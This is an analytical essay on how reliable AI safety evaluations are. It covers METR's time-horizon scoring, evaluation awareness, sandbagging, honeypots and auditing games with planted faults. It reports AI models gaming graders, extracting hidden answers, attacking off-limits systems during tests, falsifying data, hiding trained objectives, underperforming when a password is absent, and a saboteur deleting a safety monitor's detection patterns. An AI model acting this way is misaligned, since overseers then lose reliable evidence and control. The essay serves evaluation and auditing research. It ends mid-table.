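METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

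METR had to decide how to score these runs, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three honestly and cheats in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, so the 50% point is at tasks shorter than 20 hours. The rate rises to 57% (four out of seven) if the tester leaves out the cheating runs, and to 70% if cheating counts as success. Both put the 50% point beyond 20 hours. If the model also succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the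 tester can't tell from the data where its success rate would fall to half, and the estimate can become enormous. METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so a reading of 270 hours is far outside the instrument's range.

Each rule has a drawback. METR's standard rule suits measuring what a model can do without cheating, but it may give too low a figure, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives too high a figure, since real projects rarely come with a hidden answer to copy. Leaving out the cheating runs here removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

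The standard rule produces the 11.3-hour figure, which is the reassuring one for somebody deciding whether the model is too weak to be dangerous. METR did not rely on it and said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose model was being tested.

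Before testers apply these rules, they have to decide which runs involved cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering work, counts a run as cheating only if the agent's commands show what it was trying to do, because models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal. AI reviewers read every run, and a person checked each finding that counted. Eleven borderline cases did not count, but the published data list them, so readers can include them and see what changes.

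### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Tests of hacking ability need an environment that the agent can't leave, because even a small gap in its isolation can make the score wrong. CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack web applications, counted one type of attack as successful if anything contacted a forbidden server. The agent was supposed to trick the application into contacting it. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents always passed, and found that the agents could contact the server directly over the test's internal network. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%.

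On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Earlier in July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

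A score from such a run no longer measures the intended task. The agent may have succeeded by using something it found outside, or failed because it spent its time on the wrong target. Other runs with the same configuration are also in doubt until somebody has read their logs, even if they looked normal. The leg-deployment result looked normal to Mars Polar Lander's engineers too.

The breach still shows that the agent could defeat real defences, which a practice target can only imitate. It is weaker evidence about what the agent would choose to do, because an agent that mistakes a real company for a practice target may believe it is following its instructions.

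### In what order to inspect an evaluation

It makes sense to start with checks that take a few hours and can invalidate everything else, and to pay expert reviewers only after the evaluation has passed them.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the score, and whether a score that is too high or one that is too low would be dangerous. For a test of dangerous abilities it is usually the low one.

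2. Run an agent that does nothing and another that refuses everything. If the idle agent scores well, repair the scoring before going on. An agent that refuses everything will pass any test made up only of harmful requests, so the test also needs harmless ones.

3. Put a known correct solution through every task. If it fails, the task, the environment or the grader is broken. Then try a correct solution written in a different way, because the official one will pass even the overly strict tests of SWE-bench Verified.

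4. List everything the agent can reach, including stored answers, test files, leftovers from earlier runs and the internet. Try to get out from inside the environment, since the configuration file may not describe what the network really allows.

5. Read complete runs, both successes and failures. Successes on the hardest tasks may reveal a shortcut, and failures on easy ones may reveal an impossible task.

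6. Compare the harness and the prompts with the way people will use the model. Check how many runs ended at a time or token limit, and whether the model had the tools it will have in use. Wording alone can have a large effect: Cartagena and Teixeira found that different system instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden action by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

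7. Give the grader some awkward cases with known answers, such as a harmful action followed by an apology, a blunt refusal without one, and a page of nonsense.

8. Recalculate the result with other reasonable thresholds and scoring rules. If the decision changes, as it could between 11 and 270 hours, publish all the readings and look for a different kind of evidence. If any of these steps leads to a repair, go back to the idle agent and run the checks again.

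## Testing an AI system that can tell it is being tested

A mirror has the same shape whether or not anybody is measuring it, so a correctly assembled null corrector would have given Perkin-Elmer a good guide to how Hubble would perform in orbit. But some systems behave differently under test, and even an accurate instrument can pass a faulty one. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to detect emissions tests and reduce emissions during them. Some AI models can now recognise tests too, though nobody programmed them to, and it is still unclear how much this changes their behaviour.

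### How Volkswagen's diesel cars passed

American regulators tested cars in a laboratory on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car drives a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions and ran the exhaust treatment at full strength only during the test. The laboratory instruments correctly measured low emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), so calibrating them would not have revealed the fault.

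Outsiders found it by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. It drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the American standard allowed, and another 5 to 20 times as much.

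A gap between road and laboratory emissions does not prove cheating, because hills and hard acceleration also raise emissions in cars that are not rigged to pass the test. Dan Carder, one of the researchers, said that trip averages three to four times the laboratory level would not surprise him, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). One Volkswagen exceeded the standard by at least 5 times and the other by at least 15. Multiples of the standard and of the laboratory level are equivalent only for a car that just meets the standard in the laboratory. The researchers had also used the same mobile equipment on the road and on the laboratory rollers, so a difference between instruments could not explain the gap.

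Regulators had to establish the cause, and Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, credits CARB with carrying the work forward. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using an illegal defeat device on 18 September 2015, almost three years after somebody first contacted the team about the project. The road tests were cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) give the award as about $69,387, roughly a third of the budget they had proposed. ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European data, covering 15 cars, 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres in total. A larger sample helps to show how big a gap is normal and which cars stand out.

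Checking whether the recall had worked also required road measurements, because laboratory results had looked good even before the repairs. Bishop's *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group* reports that NOx emissions fell by 83%, or by 91% among cars with the complete repair.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. People often use the term for three different claims, which need different evidence:

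- **The model recognises the test.** Researchers can ask it to tell tests from real use, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.
- **The model says so.** Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can count how often it mentions a test, which they call verbalised awareness.
- **The model acts differently because of it.** To show this, researchers have to change the awareness, keep the task the same and compare the behaviour.

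A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models in eight experiments, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its report on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. "Oversight gaming" means that the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Another AI model judges whether this has happened by reading the chain of thought, which OpenAI notes cannot establish cause.

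A simple formula shows what awareness could do to a score. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₂ its rate in the others. The test measures

m = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂

In real use the model rarely has reason to suspect a test, so r₂ is the better guide to what it will do there. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then r₁ is zero and

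r₂ = m / (1 − a)

Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of test runs. If it recognised 40% of the tests as tests, it misbehaved in at most 1.7% of the others, but if it recognised 95%, that rate could be as high as 20%. This assumes that the tests it recognised were otherwise like the rest.

A test in which a model never misbehaves is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of misbehaviour is about 3/n, so 1,000 clean runs suggest a rate below 0.3%. If the model recognised 950 of those runs as tests and might have behaved well for that reason, only the other 50 count as evidence, and the limit rises to 6%.

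### How often models mention or recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that verbalised awareness of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Later figures are often higher. In June 2026, Anthropic described verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as "significantly higher than in prior models". When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had done so in 27.7% at the high setting.

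These rates depend heavily on the test, so they can't be put on a single trend line. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of runs. OpenAI also warns that models may stop writing their reasoning legibly as training continues, which would make the chain of thought a worse guide. A falling rate could mean that the tests have become more realistic, or that the model has stopped mentioning what it recognises.

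Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An AI investigator with tools for interpreting this activity reviews a transcript, and an AI judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. By this measure, awareness affected a choice in 32% of test transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

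These percentages do not show whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much, and cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 contains little about either. This affects how to interpret the other results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. The audit overstates how well the model behaves if awareness improved its conduct in many of the 36%, but the score may be about right if awareness mostly prompted harmless choices, such as remarking that a scenario looked artificial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

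### What happens when researchers change the awareness

Researchers can directly test how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by weakening or strengthening that awareness. One method, activation steering, is to find the pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising a test and suppress it while the model works. A simpler method is to tell the model it is being tested.

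| Model | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Suppressed awareness | Modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, limited effects elsewhere |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Suppressed awareness | More cooperation with misuse, limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told the model it was in a benchmark | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% of runs |
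| Claude Fable 5.2 | Told the model it was in a benchmark | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs |

The first result comes from an Anthropic report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The second comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of another Anthropic report. According to that summary, Mythos Preview still misbehaved less with its awareness suppressed than Opus 4.6 did in its normal state. So awareness had made Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was, but did not explain all of its advantage over the older model.

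The 2025 joint study by Apollo and OpenAI also found causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduced covert rule-breaking and that a lack of awareness increased it.

The Fable results come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which describes them as very tentative. The researcher took a task containing a honeypot, a planted opportunity to cheat, and added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line hardly affected Fable 5.1, but it cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating by about four fifths. The researcher tried only this line, picked as the most "telling" of the prompt changes from earlier work, so other hints might have a smaller effect. The experiment also does not show how often Fable 5.2 recognises a test without being told.

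peralice also tried Fable 5.2 on a task with an accidental flaw that nobody had planted as a trap, and it cheated. The researcher's impression was that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, although it cheated only about a third as often on a set of planted opportunities. If that holds up, the low honeypot score mainly shows that the model avoids honeypots.

These experiments give reason to take evaluation awareness into account, but not to throw out every clean result. Most of the measured effects are modest, but they vary with the model and the kind of behaviour. A test of Fable 5.1 would have suggested that awareness hardly mattered, which would have been wrong for the next version. Someone therefore needs to repeat the experiment on each new model, as engineers do with a test after changing the hardware.

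Steering a model by suppressing a pattern of activity may also disturb something unrelated, such as the model's caution. Researchers can check for this by suppressing other patterns of similar strength and seeing whether behaviour changes just as much.

### Two readings of GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI's honeypot test gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and the chance to attack a nearby, off-limits system instead of solving them. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation is contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs.

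The objection weakens the result, but perhaps less than it seems to. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning of this kind was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. Sol also reasoned about that, and about how the honeypot was built, yet it still attacked often. Evidently, awareness alone does not make a model behave well. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may just behave differently when it suspects a trap, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

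Apollo's tests had a similar outcome. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days to test and found high rates of test awareness. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

Under the worst-case formula, Astra's rate in unrecognised tests would be as high as Sol's 36% only if 1 − a were 0.0017/0.36, or about 0.5%. Test awareness could therefore explain the difference only if Astra recognised about 99.5% of the runs and behaved well in all of them. That is about twice the highest rate at which it mentioned a test in any of Apollo's environments. Silent recognition on this scale is possible, especially if all 10,000 runs used much the same scenario, since a model that recognises it once may recognise it nearly every time.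 So Apollo was right to be cautious about Astra's absolute safety, but the gap between the two models is harder to dismiss.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises with simulated internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes correctly. AISI noted that if Astra attacked only because it knew that nothing was real, the result would be notably weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits. A model that misbehaves only when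 it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it can reliably recognise one.

### Deliberate underperformance

Tests of dangerous abilities have a different problem, because in these tests a low score is reassuring. A model could deliberately score lower than it is able to, which is called *sandbagging*. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's concern that people could instruct a model to sandbag, or that the model could choose to do so itself, for instance to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

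The evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests is stronger than the evidence that they do so unprompted. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, and monitors built to detect sandbagging failed to catch it. This does not show that Astra held back in its real capability tests, but the monitors might have missed it if it had. A lack of alerts from them would therefore be weak evidence that Astra performed as well as it could.

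A high score earned without cheating shows that a model has the ability being tested, but a low score may only mean that the model did not use it. Testers can look for suspicious gaps, such as wrong answers to easy questions in one dangerous subject alongside right answers to harder ones in related subjects. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on some of the tasks and check whether its score on the others jumps. Neither method is conclusive, because models have real gaps in their knowledge and brief training can teach a new skill as well as uncover an existing one.

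Awareness of being tested can also raise a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) reports that in some runs of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and obtained its answers. Points earned this way don't measure the ability to find obscure facts. In a later check, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong, which lowered the score slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, it found 11 unintended solutions. When it reran those problems with the leaks removed, the agents still solved eight of them.

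### How to make the test more like real use

Volkswagen's software could not recognise an emissions test done on the highway. Similarly, a test that resembles an AI model's normal work will be harder for the model to recognise. Testers have several ways to make tests more like real use.

To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic now models some scenarios on real incidents. But a test of whether a model will steal a password has to give it a chance to steal one, and real work seldom offers such an easy chance. Testers who remove an obvious clue may also miss others. Because a model may recognize a test without saying so in its chain of thought, testers should also check realism in another way, for example by asking a model to pick out the real transcript from a pair.

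Readings of a model's internal states can reveal awareness that the model doesn't mention, and steering can show whether that awareness affects its behavior. But outsiders rarely have the necessary access. Apollo could not even read Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5. The scores also depend on AI judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that when the judges come from the same family as the model under test, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

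OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags are independent, chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large.

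Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%. When every task in which either model did so is excluded, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, though silent awareness could. To check realism, GPT-5.6 Sol compared each replay with the original and picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. However, Astra may notice things that Sol misses.

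Replay also tests only situations that have already come up. Ordinary coding work contains few opportunities for a catastrophe, so even tens of thousands of tasks provide little evidence of how the model would act if it had one. Other models took the earlier steps in each conversation, and Astra might have ended up in different situations if it had taken them itself. OpenAI treats the results more as a guide to internal use than to use by customers, who set different tasks.

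**Comparison with behaviour after release.** This is closest to what the West Virginia team did, because it tests the system in real use. Based on the replay, the same monitor should raise about 63 serious flags for Astra in 100,000 comparable tasks. If it raised 135, Astra would be doing no better than Sol did in the replay, and OpenAI would have to find out whether the tasks had changed or the model had behaved better in the simulation than in real use.

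A low count would be harder to interpret. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, and the company reports that Astra's contains less incriminating information than those of earlier models, so the monitors could have failed to detect some misbehaviour. The comparison also comes too late to prevent the first harm. A developer can limit that harm by starting with a small group of users and restricted permissions, as OpenAI did internally before giving more of its staff access to Astra. But a model that behaves well with restricted permissions may behave differently with broader ones, so the comparison has to continue as the developer relaxes the limits.

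## Calibrating an AI evaluation with known faults and independent graders

Before a release, researchers can use a positive control to estimate how much an AI evaluation misses. They train a model to have a known fault, confirm that the fault is present, and give the model to testers who don't know what the fault is. Better designs also include models without a planted fault. Safety researchers call the faulty model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use, and they call the exercise an *auditing game*.

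The exercise can produce a detection rate, d, which is the share of faulty models that the testers flag, and a false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of clean models that they flag. Neither is much use alone, since a tester who flags every model has a perfect detection rate.

### Anthropic's model with a hidden objective

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where people would prefer a different answer. They taught it 52 invented biases of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to conceal this objective when asked. The project took several months.

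Four teams examined the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, a lead author, described such audits as taking a team a few days. One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message. The model had been trained to conceal its objective only in its role as an assistant, and it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user.

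Three successes are limited evidence, because even if each team with full access had only a 37% chance of success, all three would succeed about one time in twenty. All the teams also examined the same faulty model, so the game could not test whether they would have reported a fault in a sound one.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internal activity solved the problem in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and a further step combined their findings. The researchers had used this problem to develop the agents, so both figures may be too high. Another agent, designed to search broadly for trouble, found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

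Finding the symptoms of a fault is easier than finding its cause. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) used an open replica of Anthropic's model to test an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. In answer to 100 general questions, the replica described 16 of the 52 behaviours but never its objective, which was to please reward models. Those 16 behaviours would be reason enough to delay a release, but a developer who trained away only those could easily leave the objective in place. The people running a game therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as finding the fault.

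### A search for deliberate underperformance

The UK's AI Security Institute included clean models in its game, and the results were much worse. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which scored below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tasks. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking exercises, and its password was a description of the available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

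The other three models were clean, but the builders gave them features that might arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a large one.

A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models, reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged only Oak correctly. It flagged all three clean models with more than 90% confidence and named Cedar as the only model fit for release. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it also cleared Oak, so it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct answers.

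The game also showed that training on one correct answer from a test restored both underperforming models' full performance on that test. The team did not have time to try this on the hacking exercises, which is why it missed Oak the second time. The method is less useful for detecting sandbagging, because training sometimes raised the scores of clean models too. But someone checking whether a model is dangerous needs its best score, and can use the score after training without deciding whether the earlier low one was deliberate.

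### Larger collections and a test of a real audit

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well many kinds of fault can be detected. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

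An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

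Some tools made the agent worse. One meant to make the models more honest cut the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models using it often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent followed those false leads.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and the agent knows it, so these figures don't include a false-alarm rate. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, but also included two benign ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour, and a researcher who does this job in real audits had two hours to judge all five.

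He got every one right. In one transcript, a saboteur had "fixed" a crashing safety monitor by deleting the patterns it used to detect deception. The agent's own reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually described each incriminating transcript correctly, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result covers only the easy case.

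| Experiment | Who searched | Faults found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Teams with weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | No clean models |
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Team with chat access only | 0 of 1 team | No clean models |
| Underperformance, first phase | Human team, 160 hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Underperformance, second phase | Same team, 80 more hours, training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
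| Anthropic's audit, 2026 | Researcher with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| AuditBench, 2026 | AI agent, chat only | 35.5% of runs | No clean models |
| AuditBench, 2026 | AI agent, best tool | 58.0% of runs | No clean models |

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers, and gave each a clean twin. They then tried ten known methods for exposing hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers from each model per method. The faulty models and their twins showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates, so these ordinary tests failed to expose the fault.

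The researchers then trained about 5% of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour. The models that already had it in hidden form learned faster than their twins to show it openly. But an auditor using this method has to guess which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

They also tried it on seven AuditBench models, after screening for those that clearly showed their planted behaviour. Anyone who runs a positive control should screen this way, because if the training didn't produce the fault, the testers' failure to find it isn't evidence about the test.

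### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that a fraction p of models have a serious fault. The chance that a model is faulty after an audit has cleared it is

P(fault | clean audit) = (1 − d)·p / ((1 − d)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p))

Take p to be 10%, as in the example at the beginning, and use AuditBench's rate of 35.5% for d. If the auditor never accuses a clean model, the result is

0.645 × 0.10 / (0.645 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.0645 / 0.9645 ≈ 6.7%

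The clean audit has lowered the risk by only a third. The table adds AuditBench's other rates and an invented false-alarm rate of 20%.

| Detection rate | Risk after a clean audit, no false alarms | Risk after a clean audit, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (hardest models) | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| 35.5% (chat only) | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| 58.0% (best tool) | 4.5% | 5.5% |

When the false-alarm rate equals the detection rate, a clean audit leaves a 10% risk unchanged. This was roughly true of the ten tricks that Kane and colleagues tried. If there were no false alarms, an auditor would have to find about 91% of faults to lower the risk from 10% to 1%.

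The AuditBench rates fit this calculation only loosely. A real auditor may suspect a model without being able to name its fault, which AuditBench would count as a failure. On the other hand, AuditBench allows ten guesses, and a developer could hardly investigate ten suspected faults in every model.

Demonstrating a high detection rate also takes many planted faults. Testers who find all of 29 planted faults can be 95% confident that their detection rate is at least 90%, provided the 29 are a fair sample of the faults they care about. Finding three out of three, as in the audit of Anthropic's saboteurs, supports only the minimum rate of 37% calculated earlier. With two clean models and no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%.

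The detection rate also depends on the size of the fault. *CleanScore* (2026) measures this for a different kind of audit, which checks whether a model does better on a benchmark's published questions than on fresh versions of them. With 100 questions, the audit detected a planted advantage of 20 percentage points in at most 4% of trials. With 400, it detected a 10-point advantage almost every time, but a 2-point advantage in only 43% of trials on one benchmark and 74% on another. A clean result from the 100-question audit is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks such an advantage, and only tests with planted advantages can show this.

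### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

Researchers plant a fault with a short burst of narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually throughout a model's training. A detection rate measured on planted faults could therefore be far too high for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their results varied widely with the method of planting. The agent was more than twice as successful with the easiest group as with the hardest.

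But planted faults can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models learned to underperform by reflex. A model that arrived at the same strategy on its own might have to reason about when to hold back, and someone reading its chain of thought could notice. They also think a single correct example might not restore the abilities of a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal. So the bias could go either way, depending on the fault and the detection method.

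One reply, which AuditBench allows, is to plant each fault in several ways and distrust any tool that works on only one of the versions. Another is to try the method on faults that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When they trained only 5% of the adjustable parameters in a small add-on to the model, it showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached when they trained all of them. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. They got a similar result with Gemma 3, which expresses distress in long conversations.

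This is good evidence that the method detects more than traces of artificial training. But other researchers had already found both faults by ordinary means, so they may be among the easier natural faults to detect, and no one can measure the method's detection rate on faults that are still undiscovered.

The objection matters more for good results than for bad ones. An audit that misses an obvious planted fault is unfit for use, whatever natural faults look like, but finding every planted fault shows only that the audit can find faults of that kind. It may still miss a model that behaves well because it recognises the audit, unless evaluation awareness was one of the planted faults. One of Anthropic's saboteurs came close to this behaviour unprompted when it considered whether a request was a test and reasoned that refusing might win it trust for later sabotage.

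### When AI models do the grading

AI models now do much of the work in these experiments. In AuditBench, a version of Claude wrote the example conversations that planted the behaviours, another Claude model searched for them, and an AI classifier decided whether the search had succeeded. Treutlein and colleagues made their saboteurs from one model and used the same model to measure how often they did damage. If that model can't recognise a certain kind of bad code, the saboteurs may write such code by mistake, and the model will miss it when grading.

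Developers also use their own models to measure important trends. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. If Claude gives Claude too much credit, the 26% figure is too high. A constant bias would distort the increase less than the 26% figure, but the bias may not be constant if the systems doing the work have become more like the grader.

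The AuditBench runs give some idea of how often AI auditors repeat each other's mistakes. With chat alone, the agent found the planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Across both behaviours it missed about 40% of the time. If misses were independent, two runs would both miss 16% of the time. In fact, treating each behaviour separately,

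P(both miss) = ½ × ((4/64)² + (47/64)²) ≈ 27%

After five runs, the figure would be 1% if the runs were independent, but it would actually be about 11%, because some behaviours remain hard for this agent however many times it is run. Knight and Leveson found the same effect in separately written programs, and it would appear as a large β in the beta-factor model.

Changing the method helps more. The researchers also gave the agent summaries from Petri, another automated auditor. With the summaries, it did worse on animal welfare (succeeding in 37 of 64 runs) and better on deference (41 of 64), so its total for the two behaviours was almost the same. But a chat-only run and a run with summaries would both miss only about 15% of the time, compared with 27% for two chat-only runs. Two runs with summaries would do about as well as the mixed pair, because the agent with summaries did not nearly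 always fail on either behaviour.

Anthropic's earlier agents show a similar pattern. A single run succeeded 13% of the time, so four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, yet many agents working together succeeded only 42% of the time. Some right answers may have been discarded when the agents' results were combined, but Anthropic also reports that the agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, and several agents can easily fixate on the same one.

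The auditors in these comparisons are all built on closely related models. Models from different developers probably share fewer mistakes, but they are trained on much of the same public text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent graders.

Graders may also prefer answers that resemble their own. Testers can check for this by having two developers' models grade the same answers. In an invented example, model A passes 90% of its own answers and 80% of model B's, while model B passes 84% of model A's answers and 82% of its own. Model A may be better, but its lead is 10 points under its own grading and 2 under model B's. The 8-point difference is the two models' favouritism added together. It doesn't show how much comes from each, or whether both share some other bias. People have to grade a sample to find that out.

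### What each remedy makes independent

| Remedy | What becomes independent | What stays shared |
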